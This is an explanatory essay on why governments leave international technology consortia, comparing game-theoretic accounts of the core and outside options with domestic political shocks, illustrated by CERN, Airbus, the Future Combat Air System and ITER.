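# Why members leave international technology consortia: better alternatives or domestic political shocks

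## What leaving a consortium means, and how a coalition is modelled

An international technology consortium is a project in which several governments, or their agencies and firms, share the cost, work and control under an agreement. Examples include CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, and the Future Combat Air System, a French, German and Spanish defence programme. Governments join because some machines cost more than one government will pay alone, or because it would be wasteful for each to build the same machine. Some later leave, stop paying, or announce that they will stay only on better terms.

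There are two competing explanations for why a government leaves a consortium. The first is that it treats membership as a deal and leaves when it can do better alone or with some of its partners. Cooperative game theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what groups can obtain by acting together, describes this behaviour. The second explanation is that domestic trouble, such as a budget crisis, an election or a new minister with other plans, leads the government to leave, even if the project is as good a deal as it was before.

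The two explanations call for different remedies. If members leave for better alternatives, the founders of a consortium should offer better terms, such as a smaller share of the bill, more contracts for the unhappy member's firms, or more say over the design. If events at home drive members out, a discount on an already fair bill will not do much, and the founders would do better with a reserve fund or a rule that lets a member miss payments and come back. A concession to a government that was never going to leave can also do harm, because it invites the others to ask for the same. Anyone proposing a jointly controlled AI project, in which several states would fund, govern and share the results of advanced AI development, also faces this choice.

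### Kinds of departure

People use "pulling out" to mean several things. Strictly, exit is a member's formal departure from a project that continues without it. In the 1980s, France left the multinational programme that became the Eurofighter and built its own aircraft, the Rafale (Meier, 2026, *France and Germany abandon joint sixth-generation fighter project*). CERN has also lost members. Library listings alongside *The obligations of CERN Member States in the event of withdrawal* (2012) include a 1961 notice of Yugoslavia's withdrawal and a 1968 notice of Spain's.

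Threatening to leave is different from leaving, and members that threaten to leave often stay. In May 2009 Austria's science minister proposed leaving CERN, but the chancellor overruled him within two weeks.

Default means failing to pay or deliver an agreed contribution while remaining a member. Under CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), a state loses its vote once its arrears exceed its dues for the current and preceding years, but it remains a member. A two-thirds majority of the other members can let it vote if they accept that it fell behind for reasons beyond its control. The treaty thus treats governments that cannot pay differently from those that will not, which is roughly the distinction between the two explanations.

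A member may also negotiate a reduced share. CERN's Council can adjust a state's contribution for special circumstances, and the only one the convention names is low national income per head. Members also join each programme separately, so a state can withdraw from one accelerator and remain in the organisation, as long as it takes part in at least one part of the basic programme.

Expulsion is a departure that the other members initiate. Two-thirds of CERN's member states can vote to expel a member that fails to meet its obligations, under a clause in Lawreader's *Verdrag tot oprichting van een Europese Organisatie voor kernphysisch onderzoek*, a Dutch publication of the treaty.

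Finally, the whole project can collapse, so that members have nothing left to leave. In June 2026 the leaders of France and Germany agreed to scrap the joint fighter at the centre of the €100 billion Future Combat Air System, according to *Germany and France drop joint fighter jet project* (Rinke, 2026). Only the fighter collapsed, however, while the wider programme shrank. A German official told AFP that work would continue on the network linking aircraft and drones (*France, Germany abandon joint fighter jet project*, AFP, 2026).

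Which cases count as evidence depends on these distinctions. A researcher who counts only formal exits will miss a government that formally remains a member but stops paying, while one who counts threats will wrongly include Austria, which threatened to leave but stayed.

### Coalition value, outside option and core

In the game-theoretic account, the consortium's members are the players, and any group of them, from a single member to all of them, is a coalition. The coalition value, written v(S), is what a coalition S can secure for itself by acting without the other members.

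For a machine that the members want in any case, costs are easier to work with than gains. Young, Okada and Hashimoto (1982), in *Cost Allocation in Water Resources Development*, studied towns that could share a water supply. They write c(S) for the cheapest way of providing the members of S with the same service, regardless of how the others get theirs. The value of a coalition is then the money its members save by building together instead of separately:

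v(S) = (the sum of c(i) over every member i of S) − c(S)

A member's outside option is the best result it can get without the consortium. It might build alone or buy a finished product from someone else, and the cost of the cheaper option is its stand-alone cost, c(i). It might also do better by leaving with one of its partners, so comparing two prices is not enough.

A side-payment is money, work or a concession given to a member as an incentive to stay. In the simple model, money passes between members without losing value, so a single number, v(S), can represent everything a coalition S can achieve. Real consortia often compensate members with factory jobs or design authority, and a job in Toulouse may be worth a good deal to France and nothing to Germany. Serrano's survey *Cooperative Games* (2007) also sets out a more general model for such cases, which replaces v(S) with a set of feasible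 outcomes.

Now suppose that someone proposes a division of the bill. Member i pays xi, and the shares add up to c(N), where N stands for all the members together. A blocking coalition is a group, possibly of one, whose members would pay more under the proposal than by themselves. In symbols, S blocks the division if the sum of xi over its members is greater than c(S). The core is the set of divisions that no coalition blocks:

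- the sum of xi over S is at most c(S), for every coalition S;
- the sum of xi over N equals c(N).

The economist Francis Edgeworth described the idea in 1881 under the name "final settlements", and Donald Gillies brought it into game theory in 1959.

### Three members and a bill of 100

In a simple example, a consortium has three members, A, B and C, which together can build the machine for 100 billion euros (the choice of unit does not matter).

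| Coalition | Cost without the others | Total if each member built alone | Saving, v(S) | Limit on the shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 60 | 0 | A pays at most 60 |
| B | 50 | 50 | 0 | B pays at most 50 |
| C | 40 | 40 | 0 | C pays at most 40 |
| A and B | 80 | 110 | 30 | C pays at least 20 |
| A and C | 75 | 100 | 25 | B pays at least 25 |
| B and C | 70 | 90 | 20 | A pays at least 30 |
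| A, B and C | 100 | 150 | 50 | the shares add up to 100 |

Each member's floor in the last column is the total cost of 100 minus what the other two would pay to build without that member. A and B can build on their own for 80, so they will not pay more than 80 together, and C must pay at least 20. A and C can build for 75, so B must pay at least 25. B and C can build for 70, so A must pay at least 30.

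Each member's minimum share is also the cost that member adds. The machine costs 80 for A and B, and 100 once C joins, so C adds 20. If C paid less than that, the other two would be subsidising it. Young and colleagues show that, whenever the shares cover the whole cost, requiring that no group pay more than it would by itself is equivalent to requiring that every group pay at least what it adds.

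Under an equal split, each member pays 33⅓, which is above all three floors and below all three stand-alone costs. Any two members together pay 66⅔, which is less than the 70, 75 or 80 that the pairs would pay by themselves. The equal split therefore lies in the core, but A saves 26⅔ compared with building alone, while C saves only 6⅔.

A's stand-alone cost of 60 never limits its share in the core, because B and C must pay at least 45 between them, which leaves A paying at most 55. If A paid 57, B 24 and C 19, A would still have no reason to leave alone. But A and C would together pay 76 for something they could build for 75, and A and B would pay 81 for something they could build for 80. A's credible threat is to leave with a partner, and an analyst who looked only at what A could do by itself would miss it.

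Side-payments can fix some cost divisions that would otherwise give members a reason to leave. If the members agree that A pays 45, B pays 40 and C pays 15, then A and B pay 85 between them and could save 5 by leaving together. C would have to pay 40 if they left, so it is better off giving each of them 2.5 to stay. The net shares become 42.5, 37.5 and 20, and A and B no longer gain by leaving.

Cost-sharing rules that sound fair can fail the test. In a water supply example from Young and colleagues, three towns could supply themselves separately for $6.5 million, $4.2 million and $1.5 million, or jointly for $10.6 million. Dividing the joint bill by population would charge the largest town about $7.07 million, more than it would spend alone.

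A core does not always exist, even when cooperation saves money overall. If the joint waterworks had cost $12.0 million, it would still have been cheaper than three separate systems at $12.2 million, but any division of the bill would have left some group with a reason to leave. The same happens for A, B and C once the joint bill exceeds 112.5.

### A test of a division, not a forecast

The core is the set of ways to divide a shared bill that give no group of members a reason to leave. It does not establish whether the members will find such a division, or whether a group with a reason to leave will do so. Serrano goes further, arguing that where players can freely form groups, we should predict an outcome that no coalition can improve upon. Governments are some way from meeting that condition, because they are bound by notice periods, parliaments and years of shared engineering.

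The prediction is only roughly accurate, even when people can regroup freely. In *The Core and the Equal Division Core*, Shinoda and Funaki (2025) had students at Waseda University in Tokyo bargain in groups of three over 120 units of experimental money. Any two could make a deal without the third, for an amount that varied from game to game. Players could make offers at any time within five minutes, and anyone left out of a deal got nothing. The experiment produced 1,200 results, half from games with a core and half from games without one.

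All three players agreed in 285 of the 600 groups with a core and 82 of the 600 without one, a large difference in the direction the theory requires. But more than half of the groups that could have reached a stable three-way deal reached no three-way deal at all, and about a third of the 285 agreements lay outside the core. The size of the core also mattered. All three players agreed in 31 of 120 groups in the game with exactly one stable division, compared with 109 in the game with the largest core.

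The comparison probably makes the core look somewhat more useful than it is. In four of the five games without a core, the strongest pair could earn the full 120 by itself, so the third player added nothing to the total. Shinoda and Funaki acknowledge that this alone may have discouraged three-way deals. The students were also making new agreements, so none of them had a membership to give up. The result supports using the core to gauge strain in a proposed deal, but is much less help in predicting who will leave an existing one, or when.

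### Domestic shocks, and what the simple model omits

A domestic shock is a change inside one member, such as a budget crisis, an election or a new priority, that did not start in the consortium. Austria's dispute with CERN began with one. According to Physics Today's *Austria averts CERN withdrawal* (2009), the science minister, Johannes Hahn, gave a tight budget as a reason for leaving, and his ministry pointed out that CERN took 70% of the ministry's funding for international cooperation in the natural sciences. The Large Hadron Collider was due to start experiments that autumn, and CERN's director general, Rolf Heuer, called it "possibly the best time in the history of CERN to be a member".

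But Hahn also wanted to spend the money, some €16 million a year, on other research, which sounds like an outside option. When cash is short, every euro becomes more valuable elsewhere, so a shock and a better alternative can both be part of the same decision. The shock is domestic if the change started inside the country, but we can't always tell where it started from a minister's stated reasons.

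The three-member example shows how a shock can fall outside the model. Suppose the members have agreed on the equal split, and a recession leads B's parliament to approve 20 instead of 33⅓. B then defaults or leaves, although no figure in the table has changed. The equal split is still in the core, and B would still have to spend 50 to build the machine alone.

The model misses a change of priorities for a different reason. The cost c(S) is the price of the same service, so the table has no row for a government that decides to do without the machine and pay nothing. Rinke reported that the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, had openly questioned whether a crewed new-generation fighter still made sense for his air force. To capture such doubts, an analyst has to count what the machine is worth to each member as well as what it costs.

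The model also treats each member as a single decision-maker, but Austria had at least two in 2009. *Austria performs U-turn over CERN pull-out* (Banks, 2009) reports that researchers there started a petition that drew more than 32,000 signatures, and that the chancellor, Werner Faymann, then overruled his minister, Hahn. Austria's share of CERN's costs and its alternatives to membership were presumably much the same when Hahn announced the departure and when Faymann cancelled it.

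The model also leaves out time, because the figures 60, 50 and 40 describe a single moment, usually the signing. Leaving can take more than a year. A CERN member's notice takes effect only at the end of the following financial year, which fits CERN's account of its meeting with Hahn, who wished to end Austrian membership at the end of 2010. Over the life of a project, members invest money in it, their engineers gain knowledge, and rival products come on the market, so a division that no coalition would block in the first year may face a blocking coalition by the sixth.

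The last omission is uncertainty. Nobody knows what a machine will cost before it is built, let alone what A and C might have spent on a version without B. Young and colleagues acknowledge that even estimates that give a project's benefits as a single number are often unreliable. A project can also have a core at average values but none in the worst case, as in a simulation in *Dynamic Coalitional TU Games* (2011). Members with different estimates can therefore disagree about whether they have a reason to leave.

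## The case that members leave when they can do better elsewhere

A government that wants a new fighter or airliner can usually get one in several ways. On the payoff view, it stays in a consortium as long as no alternative is better. Moravcsik writes in *The European armaments industry at the crossroads* (1990) that a government can import weapons, build a foreign design under licence, develop weapons with other countries, or develop and produce them at home. He estimates that in the late 1980s France got about 80% of its major weapons from domestic projects and West Germany about 45%, so a French threat to build alone was more credible than a German one.

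Building alone is expensive because one country bears all the fixed costs and makes fewer aircraft, so it gains less from practice. Moravcsik puts fixed costs at 30 to 40% of the total for a fighter that one European country develops, and cites a rule of thumb that the unit price of aircraft falls by 15 to 20% each time production doubles. Suppose a country would spend 100 on its own fighter, 35 of it on fixed costs. If a second country orders the same number, and production gets 15% cheaper, each pays about 73. With a third equal partner, each pays about 62. The second country saves its partner 27, but the third saves the other two only 11 each, not counting the cost of meeting a third air force's requirements. Two countries that find a third partner difficult therefore don't give up much by going ahead without it.

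### How a cost overrun empties the core

In the example of A, B and C, the three members split a bill of 100 equally. If the joint cost rises to 110 while the cost for any two of them to build alone stays at 80, 75 or 70, each member's share rises to 36⅔. B and C then pay 73⅓ together for a machine they could build by themselves for 70, so they have a reason to leave even though their alternative has not improved.

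Other divisions still work. If A pays 42, B 36 and C 32, no pair can do better. A has to bear more than a third because the other two can replace it most cheaply. But the room for agreement has shrunk, as the minimum shares show:

| Joint cost | A pays at least | B pays at least | C pays at least | Sum of the minimums | Room left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 25 | 20 | 75 | 25 |
| 110 | 40 | 35 | 30 | 105 | 5 |
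| 112.5 | 42.5 | 37.5 | 32.5 | 112.5 | 0 |
| 115 | 45 | 40 | 35 | 120 | −5 |

Each extra 1 on the joint bill raises each of the three minimums by 1, so their total rises by 3 and the room for agreement shrinks by 2. A 12.5% overrun eliminates that room. At 115, the minimums add up to more than the bill, so the core is empty, meaning no split of the bill can meet all three. Side-payments can't help because they only redistribute the same total.

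Yet at 115 the three-member project is still the cheapest way to give everyone the machine. The next cheapest arrangement, in which A and B build together and C builds alone, costs 120. But no arrangement lasts. Suppose A and C leave and build together for 75, with A paying 40 and C paying 35. B would have to spend 50 alone, so it offers C a joint project in which C pays 33 and B pays 37. A now faces a bill of 60, so it offers B a joint project in which B pays 35 and A pays 45. C would then have to pay 40 alone, so it offers A the first deal again, which is cheaper for both of them, and the cycle repeats.

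The overrun gives members a reason to leave only because it raises the cost of the joint project and not the cost of the alternatives. If the machine is 15% more expensive for everybody to build, the pairs' costs rise to 92, 86.25 and 80.5, and no pair would save by leaving an equal split of 115, just as none would have saved by leaving the equal split of 100. Founders should therefore worry about overruns caused by the partnership itself, such as those from conflicting requirements or duplicate assembly lines.

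The limit of 112.5 is half the sum of the three pair costs. It is an instance of a general condition that two mathematicians, Olga Bondareva (1963) and Lloyd Shapley (1967), found independently. Imagine that each member divides its time among several coalitions, so that A spends half its time building with B and half with C. Give every coalition S a weight λ(S) of zero or more, chosen so that, for each member, the weights of the coalitions it belongs to add up to 1. The core contains at least one division if and only if, for every such choice of weights,

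the sum of λ(S) × c(S) over all coalitions S ≥ c(N)

The condition means that no part-time combination of smaller projects may cost less than the whole. It is necessary because, in a core division, the members of each coalition S pay no more than c(S). Multiplying each coalition's payments by its weight and adding them up counts every member's payment exactly once. The total is therefore c(N), so c(N) cannot exceed the weighted sum of the costs. The proof that the condition is also sufficient uses the duality theorem of linear programming. For A, B and C, the binding weights are one half on each pair, and the weighted sum is 40 + 37.5 + 35 = 112.5.

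### When an alternative changes the terms

A member with an alternative may use it to bargain rather than leave. Economists use the outside-option principle, associated with Ken Binmore, Avner Shaked and John Sutton, to work out how much the member can gain.

Suppose two governments are bargaining over a saving of 30, and neither gets anything until they agree. If they are equally patient, they settle on about 15 each. If one of them then receives an outside offer worth 10, the split stays the same, because leaving for 10 would be foolish when staying brings 15, and its partner knows this. A common way of modelling the offer would instead give that government 20, which is its 10 plus half of the remaining 20. An offer worth 18 does change the terms, because the government would take it. The partner then has to concede 18, but no more, and keeps 12. Only an offer worth more than the whole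 30 ends the partnership.

In a laboratory experiment that the three economists published in 1989, this rule predicted the deals better than splitting the difference did. The rule assumes that both sides know what the outside offer is worth, which is seldom true of an unbuilt aircraft. Even so, it gives partners a reason to ignore most threats to leave. It also means that an alternative can improve for years without visible effect and then suddenly matter, so a departure that looks abrupt may have a gradual cause.

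### Fair return and the limits of compensation

The members in the example could pay each other to stay, but this is harder in European arms projects because of fair return, or *juste retour*. Moravcsik defines this as a rule that a country's share of the work and of the costs matches the share of the output its government buys. A government that orders a third of the aircraft pays a third of the costs, and its country's factories do a third of the work.

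If A, B and C order equal numbers, fair return requires them to split the bill equally, which B and C refuse to do once it reaches 110. To keep them, A would have to pay at least 3⅓ more. Fair return would then entitle A's firms to 3⅓ more of the work, at the expense of firms in B and C. A discount of 2 that cost its firms 2 of work would be worth only 1 to a government that values a euro of contracts at home at 50 cents, and nothing to one that values it at a full euro.

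Members can still bargain over the quality of the work, since designing a wing is worth more to a country than riveting one, although Moravcsik notes that they generally try to share the demanding tasks evenly too. They can also balance gains across projects. In 1988, defence ministers of the European NATO countries approved a plan under which each country's gains would balance out over an "appropriate" period rather than within every project. A country that lost on a fighter project could then be compensated on a helicopter project, provided that there was one and that its partners still recognised the debt.

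Economists dislike fair return because it works like a cartel, dividing the market and suppressing competition. It can force a project to give work to a firm that is not the best for the job. Critics also blame it for slow diplomacy, duplicate production lines, and delays when no main contractor is clearly in charge. If they are right, fair return threatens a consortium by raising the joint cost and by blocking the payments that would keep members in.

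Moravcsik thinks the critics exaggerate the cost. One popular estimate is that the unit cost of a weapon rises with the square root of the number of countries developing it. He traces this to a French official's rough guess in the 1970s and finds no data behind it. In his figures for fighters, joint European projects deliver performance slightly more cheaply than single-country ones and take only slightly longer. The programme for the Tornado, a British, German and Italian combat aircraft, employed no more than 300 central administrators and ran 10 to 15% over budget. He also argues that the critics compare fair return with a free market that doesn't exist. For the largest systems, competition would mean paying for two development programmes or ending up with a monopoly, and no government would let its main aircraft maker fail.

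His evidence is enough to reject the square-root rule, but it gives less reason to dismiss overruns. He adjusts the Tornado figure for inflation, exchange rates and changes in military specifications. Differences between partners' needs probably cause some of those specification changes, so adjusting for them may remove some of the cost of working together. In the example above, an overrun of 10% was enough to give B and C a reason to reject an equal split.

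### Partners who are also rivals

A project can save every member money and still give one of them a reason to leave, if it helps a partner become a competitor. Jonathan Tucker's *Partners and rivals* (1991) builds this risk into a model of two players, such as firms, one stronger than the other, and derives two principles. Under the disparity principle, the stronger side gains little from a very weak partner, most from a moderately weaker one, and less again from a near-equal. Under the compensation principle, the two sides collaborate only if the weaker one makes up for the stronger one's loss of position, through a side-payment or by accepting worse terms.

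A footnote gives the stronger side's net payoff as

y = κx − αeˣ

The variable x is the weaker side's capability divided by the stronger side's, so x = 1 means they are equal. The coefficient κ scales the benefit of working together, and α reflects how much the stronger side minds losing ground. The benefit rises linearly with x, while the cost of losing ground rises exponentially. The slope of the payoff curve is κ − αeˣ, so the payoff peaks at x = ln(κ/α), where the slope is zero. A larger α moves the peak to a smaller x, so the more the stronger side minds losing ground, the weaker the partner it prefers.

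At the peak, αeˣ equals κ, so the payoff is κ(x − 1). The disparity principle holds only if the peak is below x = 1, where the payoff at the peak is negative. For example, with κ = 2 and α = 1, the payoff peaks at −0.61, when x = 0.69, and falls to −0.72 between equals. Under this formula, the stronger side needs a side-payment even from its ideal partner.

That result, however, depends on the formula subtracting α from the stronger side's payoff even when its partner has no capability. If eˣ − 1 replaces eˣ, so that a powerless partner poses no threat, the peak stays at 0.69 but the payoff there becomes 0.39. The curve still has a hump, but it is no longer true that the leader always needs paying.

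Tucker tested the model on two Franco-German projects. The first was the Alpha Jet, a trainer and ground-support aircraft that Dassault of France developed with Dornier of West Germany. The gap between the partners was moderate, which favours collaboration in the model, and they did build the aircraft. The second was the fighter project that France left in the 1980s, where the gap was small.

Tucker interviewed engineers, managers and officials in both countries, but two cases are limited evidence. A front-line fighter also involves more money and prestige than a trainer, so the capability gap was not the only difference between the two cases. The capability measure is questionable too, because Tucker ranks each firm from 1 to 5 and divides one rank by the other, although nothing guarantees that a firm ranked 4 is twice as capable as a firm ranked 2. The model also has only two players, so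 it cannot represent two members going ahead without a third, as happened to Britain at Airbus.

### Britain leaves Airbus

Airbus began as a British, French and West German plan for a wide-bodied airliner for short routes. Under a memorandum of September 1967, Britain and France each took 37.5% of the work and Germany 25%, according to *Trouble and strife*, part of Airbus' own company history. Sud Aviation of France led the project, Hawker Siddeley was the British partner, and Rolls-Royce was to supply a new engine, the RB207.

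Lynch and Johnman's *Technological Non-Co-operation* (2006) draws on cabinet papers to show that British officials openly compared Airbus with the alternatives. In July 1967, ministers agreed to go on to the next stage of Airbus, partly hoping to keep the design open until Lockheed, an American manufacturer, had chosen an engine for its own wide-bodied airliner. In November, the government's chief scientific adviser, Solly Zuckerman, warned that Rolls-Royce's attempt to win Lockheed's engine order might drive the French out of Airbus and then fail, leaving Britain with neither. In December, the technology minister, Anthony Wedgwood Benn, estimated that British sales of civil aircraft over ten years would be £1,500 million if the industry carried on alone and £2,750 million if it joined a well-organised European one. Those figures favoured staying, and ministers backed Airbus that month.

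Within a year and a half the comparison had changed. In March 1968 Lockheed chose a different Rolls-Royce engine, the RB211, which gave Rolls-Royce a way into the American market without Airbus. In May Boeing announced a direct competitor. In December the Airbus firms withdrew their design and proposed a smaller aircraft, the A300B. According to *European Airbus* in Hansard, the official record of debates, Benn told Parliament that the airlines had not responded encouragingly to the earlier proposals and that Rolls-Royce was stopping work on the RB207. The new aircraft might use the RB211, but the French and Germans would not guarantee it.

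Britain also had a possible aircraft of its own, the BAC 3-11, which the British Aircraft Corporation was designing with 240 seats and two RB211 engines. Benn's ministry calculated that it would need much less government money than Airbus. On 25 March 1969 the cabinet decided not to take part in the A300B but left Benn free to reopen the question if the terms improved materially, as one would expect if Britain was leaving because of the terms.

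Historians emphasize slightly different causes. Sakade (2015), in *Riding Two Horses*, says the government lost enthusiasm once Rolls-Royce had the Lockheed order. Lynch and Johnman give more weight to doubts about whether Airbus could sell against Boeing, and say the lack of an engine guarantee finally decided the matter. Both accounts fit the payoff view. So does a 1967 remark by Douglas Jay, the trade minister, who wanted to keep Rolls-Royce's technical knowledge from SNECMA, the French engine maker, in case the Airbus project failed and the French used that knowledge for themselves. This is the fear in Tucker's model.

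The other two members' behavior was consistent with the core. In February 1969 the German cabinet had decided to build the A300B with France alone if Britain refused. Since they could proceed without Britain, they had little reason to offer it an engine guarantee to keep it in. They did need Hawker Siddeley's wings, and the German minister Franz Josef Strauss arranged for West Germany to pay 60% of the wing's development costs in return for a fixed-price contract. Hawker Siddeley kept the work but had no say in decisions. Britain therefore lost less by leaving than it might have, because the partners paid for the part of its contribution that they could not replace.

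Better alternatives explain less well why Britain stayed in Airbus for the previous two years. By the end of 1966, officials in the aviation ministry doubted Airbus could sell the 300 aircraft it needed to break even. Ministers stayed in partly because they hoped joint technology would help Britain into the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union. They stayed even after President de Gaulle told them in January 1967 that technical co-operation did not require membership, and after he vetoed the British application later that year. Waiting for Lockheed partly explains the delay in leaving, but not the decision to back Airbus again after the veto.

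The government was also divided. The Treasury opposed the project and the Foreign Office defended it, while Benn moved from support to neutrality and, five weeks after the cabinet's decision, asked for it to be reversed. Roy Jenkins had proposed Airbus to the French in 1965 as aviation minister, but by 1968 he was chancellor, in charge of the budget, and wanted to leave at once. That December he offered to drop his objection to continuing welfare milk if Airbus were cancelled, so he was weighing Airbus against other public spending as well as against the BAC 3-11.

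Later events are even harder to reconcile with the payoff view. In December 1970, according to Hansard (1970), ministers could pay about £144 million towards the BAC 3-11 and its engine, or accept an invitation to rejoin the A300B for about £30 million, or £100 million with a Rolls-Royce engine. The government abandoned the BAC 3-11 that month, according to *Perfidious Albion?*, a study of the withdrawal, but it did not rejoin Airbus either. Two months later Rolls-Royce was bankrupt, largely because of the Lockheed contract. If Britain had left for a better alternative, it should have wanted to return once that alternative was gone. Perhaps the wing contract already gave it most of what it wanted. A change of government did not bring Britain back either, although Edward Heath, the new prime minister, was keen to join the European Community.

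### Britain returns, and what it paid

By 1978 the state owned the main airframe company, now called British Aerospace, as well as Rolls-Royce and British Airways. British Aerospace had several offers to compare:

- **Boeing** wanted it to build the wings of the new 757 as a subcontractor. According to Sakade, the two companies' cost estimates for 400 sets of wings were £250 million apart, and British Aerospace would have had no part in the design.
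- **McDonnell Douglas**, another American manufacturer, would not go as far as an equal partnership on its own proposed airliner.
- **Going it alone** with a stretched version of an older British jet would have cost something like £300 million to develop, as Paterson (1978), in *Reaching for the sky*, reported at the time.
- **Airbus** offered full membership, and Hawker Siddeley's wing contract had kept that door open, as Kingsley-Jones of the aviation magazine *Flight* observes.

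British Aerospace chose Airbus, and a minister, Les Huckfield, later told Parliament that the company had rejected Boeing on strictly commercial grounds (Hansard, 1979). He said the Boeing work would have used only a limited range of skills, exposed the company to wide swings in production, and failed to keep its design teams together. The payoff view is most convincing in a case like this, where the member had real offers and took the best one.

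But it was the best one only for British Aerospace. Rolls-Royce wanted to power the 757, and British Airways wanted to fly it. James Callaghan's government let each company follow its own interest, so British Airways ordered 19 of the Boeing aircraft with Rolls-Royce engines while British Aerospace negotiated with Airbus. Britain did not have to weigh the three companies' outside options against each other.

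Hansard (1978) records the terms of re-entry, which gave British Aerospace a 20% share from January 1979. Major decisions would now need a majority of more than 80%, up from 75%, so the other members, who held 80% between them, could no longer outvote it. They protected themselves against its divided loyalties by keeping the 75% rule for the first few years for decisions on developing existing Airbus models that were competing with British-engined aircraft. All the members also promised not to join rival projects without the others' consent.

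British Aerospace itself asked for a 20% share, so the fall from 37.5% should not be read as a penalty for having left. The investment figures are also hard to compare. Membership would require about £250 million by 1983, against the £30 million of 1970, but the later figure is in 1978 prices and covers a new aircraft, the A310, as well as the A300. The government gave British Aerospace up to £50 million towards this investment, which was state aid to the company and not an entry fee to the partners.

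The French government also wanted British Airways to order the A310, and for weeks it held up an agreement that the companies had already reached. Then Laker Airways, a private British airline, ordered ten Airbus A300s for its own reasons. The French government chose to treat this as a British purchase and, by mid-October, no longer insisted on the British Airways order. British officials believed that French industry had wanted the deal all along and that the obstacle was President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing. Laker's order was worth something to Airbus, but it was not a concession by the British government. The better explanation for the French change of position is that Giscard needed a British order to point to for domestic political reasons, which a comparison of costs would not include.

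It was also unclear whether Airbus would be profitable for Britain. In the debate recorded in Hansard, the Conservative Norman Tebbit quoted a leaked Treasury memorandum forecasting that the A310 could lose Britain £110 million. Huckfield did not dispute the figure, but answered that sales, costs and exchange rates might all turn out differently, and that the country needed to keep its ability to design airliners. An analyst should probably count that ability as part of the payoff. But if analysts add such benefits only after seeing what a government chose, every choice will look like the best available, and the payoff view will not predict anything.

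The re-entry agreement also entitled British Aerospace to a substantial share of future Airbus programmes. The most valuable of these was the A320, a smaller airliner that the partners launched in the 1980s. The government put £249.3 million of launch aid into it, according to Hansard (1990), and Hayward, in *Airbus Industrie A320*, estimates that the government recovered the money several times over. The leaked forecast covered only the A310, so it left out the A320, which became the best reason for joining.

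## The case that budgets, elections and new priorities drive members out

When Roy Jenkins offered to spare welfare milk if his colleagues cancelled Airbus, he was trying to balance a budget, not comparing Airbus with another airliner. On the domestic view, governments make most decisions to leave in this way. The people who decide have to consider voters, rival departments and spending limits, so they can drop a project even when it is still as good a deal for the country as when it joined.

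### Two tables at once

The standard theory comes from the political scientist Robert Putnam, whose *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988) describes international bargaining as a two-level game. A head of government sits at one table with foreign counterparts and at another with legislators, agencies, party leaders and interest groups from home. A sensible move at one table, such as raising energy prices, can be ruinous at the other.

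Any agreement the governments reach must then win approval at home. Putnam calls this ratification, which can include a vote in parliament or, in a debtor country that has promised its creditors an austerity programme, the cooperation of the unions. A country's win-set is the set of all possible agreements that would gain the necessary majority at home in a yes-or-no vote. The vote has to be yes or no because every side must approve the same text, so an amendment reopens the negotiation. Agreement is possible only where the win-sets overlap.

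American law nearly specifies a win-set for ITER, an experimental fusion reactor that the European Union, China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States are building in southern France. According to the Congressional Research Service's *ITER* (2025), Congress authorised the energy secretary in 2005 to negotiate American membership, but only on certain terms. American firms had to make at least a proportionate share of the high-technology components, which is a version of fair return, and the United States could not be liable for overruns on components that other members made. An agreement without those terms would have failed in Washington however much money it saved.

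The win-set and the core can differ, as they did when B's parliament would approve only 20 towards the machine that costs 100. Win-sets also show whether the partners could make up the difference. If the parliaments of A and C will approve at most 40 and 35, the three limits add up to 95, so no division of the cost can pass all three parliaments.

Putnam distinguishes two ways of breaking an agreement. In voluntary defection, a government could comply but reneges because it gains by doing so, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Involuntary defection occurs when a government can't deliver what it agreed to because ratification fails. This happened in the trade negotiations of the 1960s, when American negotiators agreed to abolish a method of valuing imports called the American Selling Price, but Congress refused.

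Robert Putnam's main case, the Bonn summit of 1978, suggests that governments worry more that a partner will be unable to deliver on a deal than that it will choose to break it. Germany and Japan promised to stimulate their economies, and President Jimmy Carter promised to free American oil prices. The Germans and Japanese acted more than six months before Carter did, which should have tempted him to renege, but he kept his promise. The negotiators had worried about whether he could get it past his opponents at home.

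Putnam adds in a footnote that negotiators who knew the win-sets for certain would never propose a deal that was going to fail, so involuntary defection from a single treaty comes from misjudging the vote. Members of a consortium must also approve funding repeatedly, and the win-sets can change between votes. The ITER agreement created a 35-year membership. If a legislature has a 2% chance of refusing the money in any one year, and the years are independent, the chance that it approves all 35 budgets is about 49%, and the chance that seven such members all do so is less than 1%. The 2% is invented, and real refusals cluster in recessions, but planners of a long project should expect missed payments even from members who are reliable in any given year.

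A small win-set can also be useful, because a negotiator who can truthfully say "I could never get it accepted at home" will often get better terms. For the same reason, a government that simply wants to leave may blame its parliament, and Putnam concedes that partners and analysts can find it hard to tell whether the obstacle is real.

### The United States leaves ITER, returns and stops paying

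In the 1990s ITER was still a design project, with the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia as partners. Their agreement expired on 21 July 1998, by which time all but the United States had signed a three-year extension. The US Department of Energy had been ready to sign for months but gave way to pressure from Congress, according to Fusion Program Notes' *ITER Extension Agreement* (1998). Physics World's *American hesitation puts ITER in limbo* (1998) blamed political infighting in Washington, with a Republican Congress insisting that the Democratic administration get its approval before signing.

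According to AIP's *ITER* (1998), a bulletin of the American Institute of Physics, the head of the Energy Department's fusion office said in late July that her staff was trying to "salvage" the agreement. On 22 September the new energy secretary, Bill Richardson, signed a one-year extension after talks with the chairman of the House subcommittee that funded his department. The same day James Sensenbrenner, who chaired the House Science Committee, accused the department of breaking its word and called the reactor unaffordable. Congress then used its spending bill for 1999 to tell the department not to sign any extension without the written consent of the responsible committees, and provided $12.2 million to finish the American work and close it down.

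The better alternative that the payoff view requires is hard to find. Issues in Science and Technology's *The ITER Decision and U.S. Fusion R&D* reports that Congress had twice in a decade rejected a new American tokamak, the doughnut-shaped magnetic chamber on which ITER is based. Princeton's large tokamak had shut down in 1997, and a machine that significantly advanced the field would have cost at least a billion dollars. The president's science advisers wanted to stay in ITER. AIP reported their argument that, if ITER proved too expensive, a smaller version was "better than no next international step toward practical fusion".

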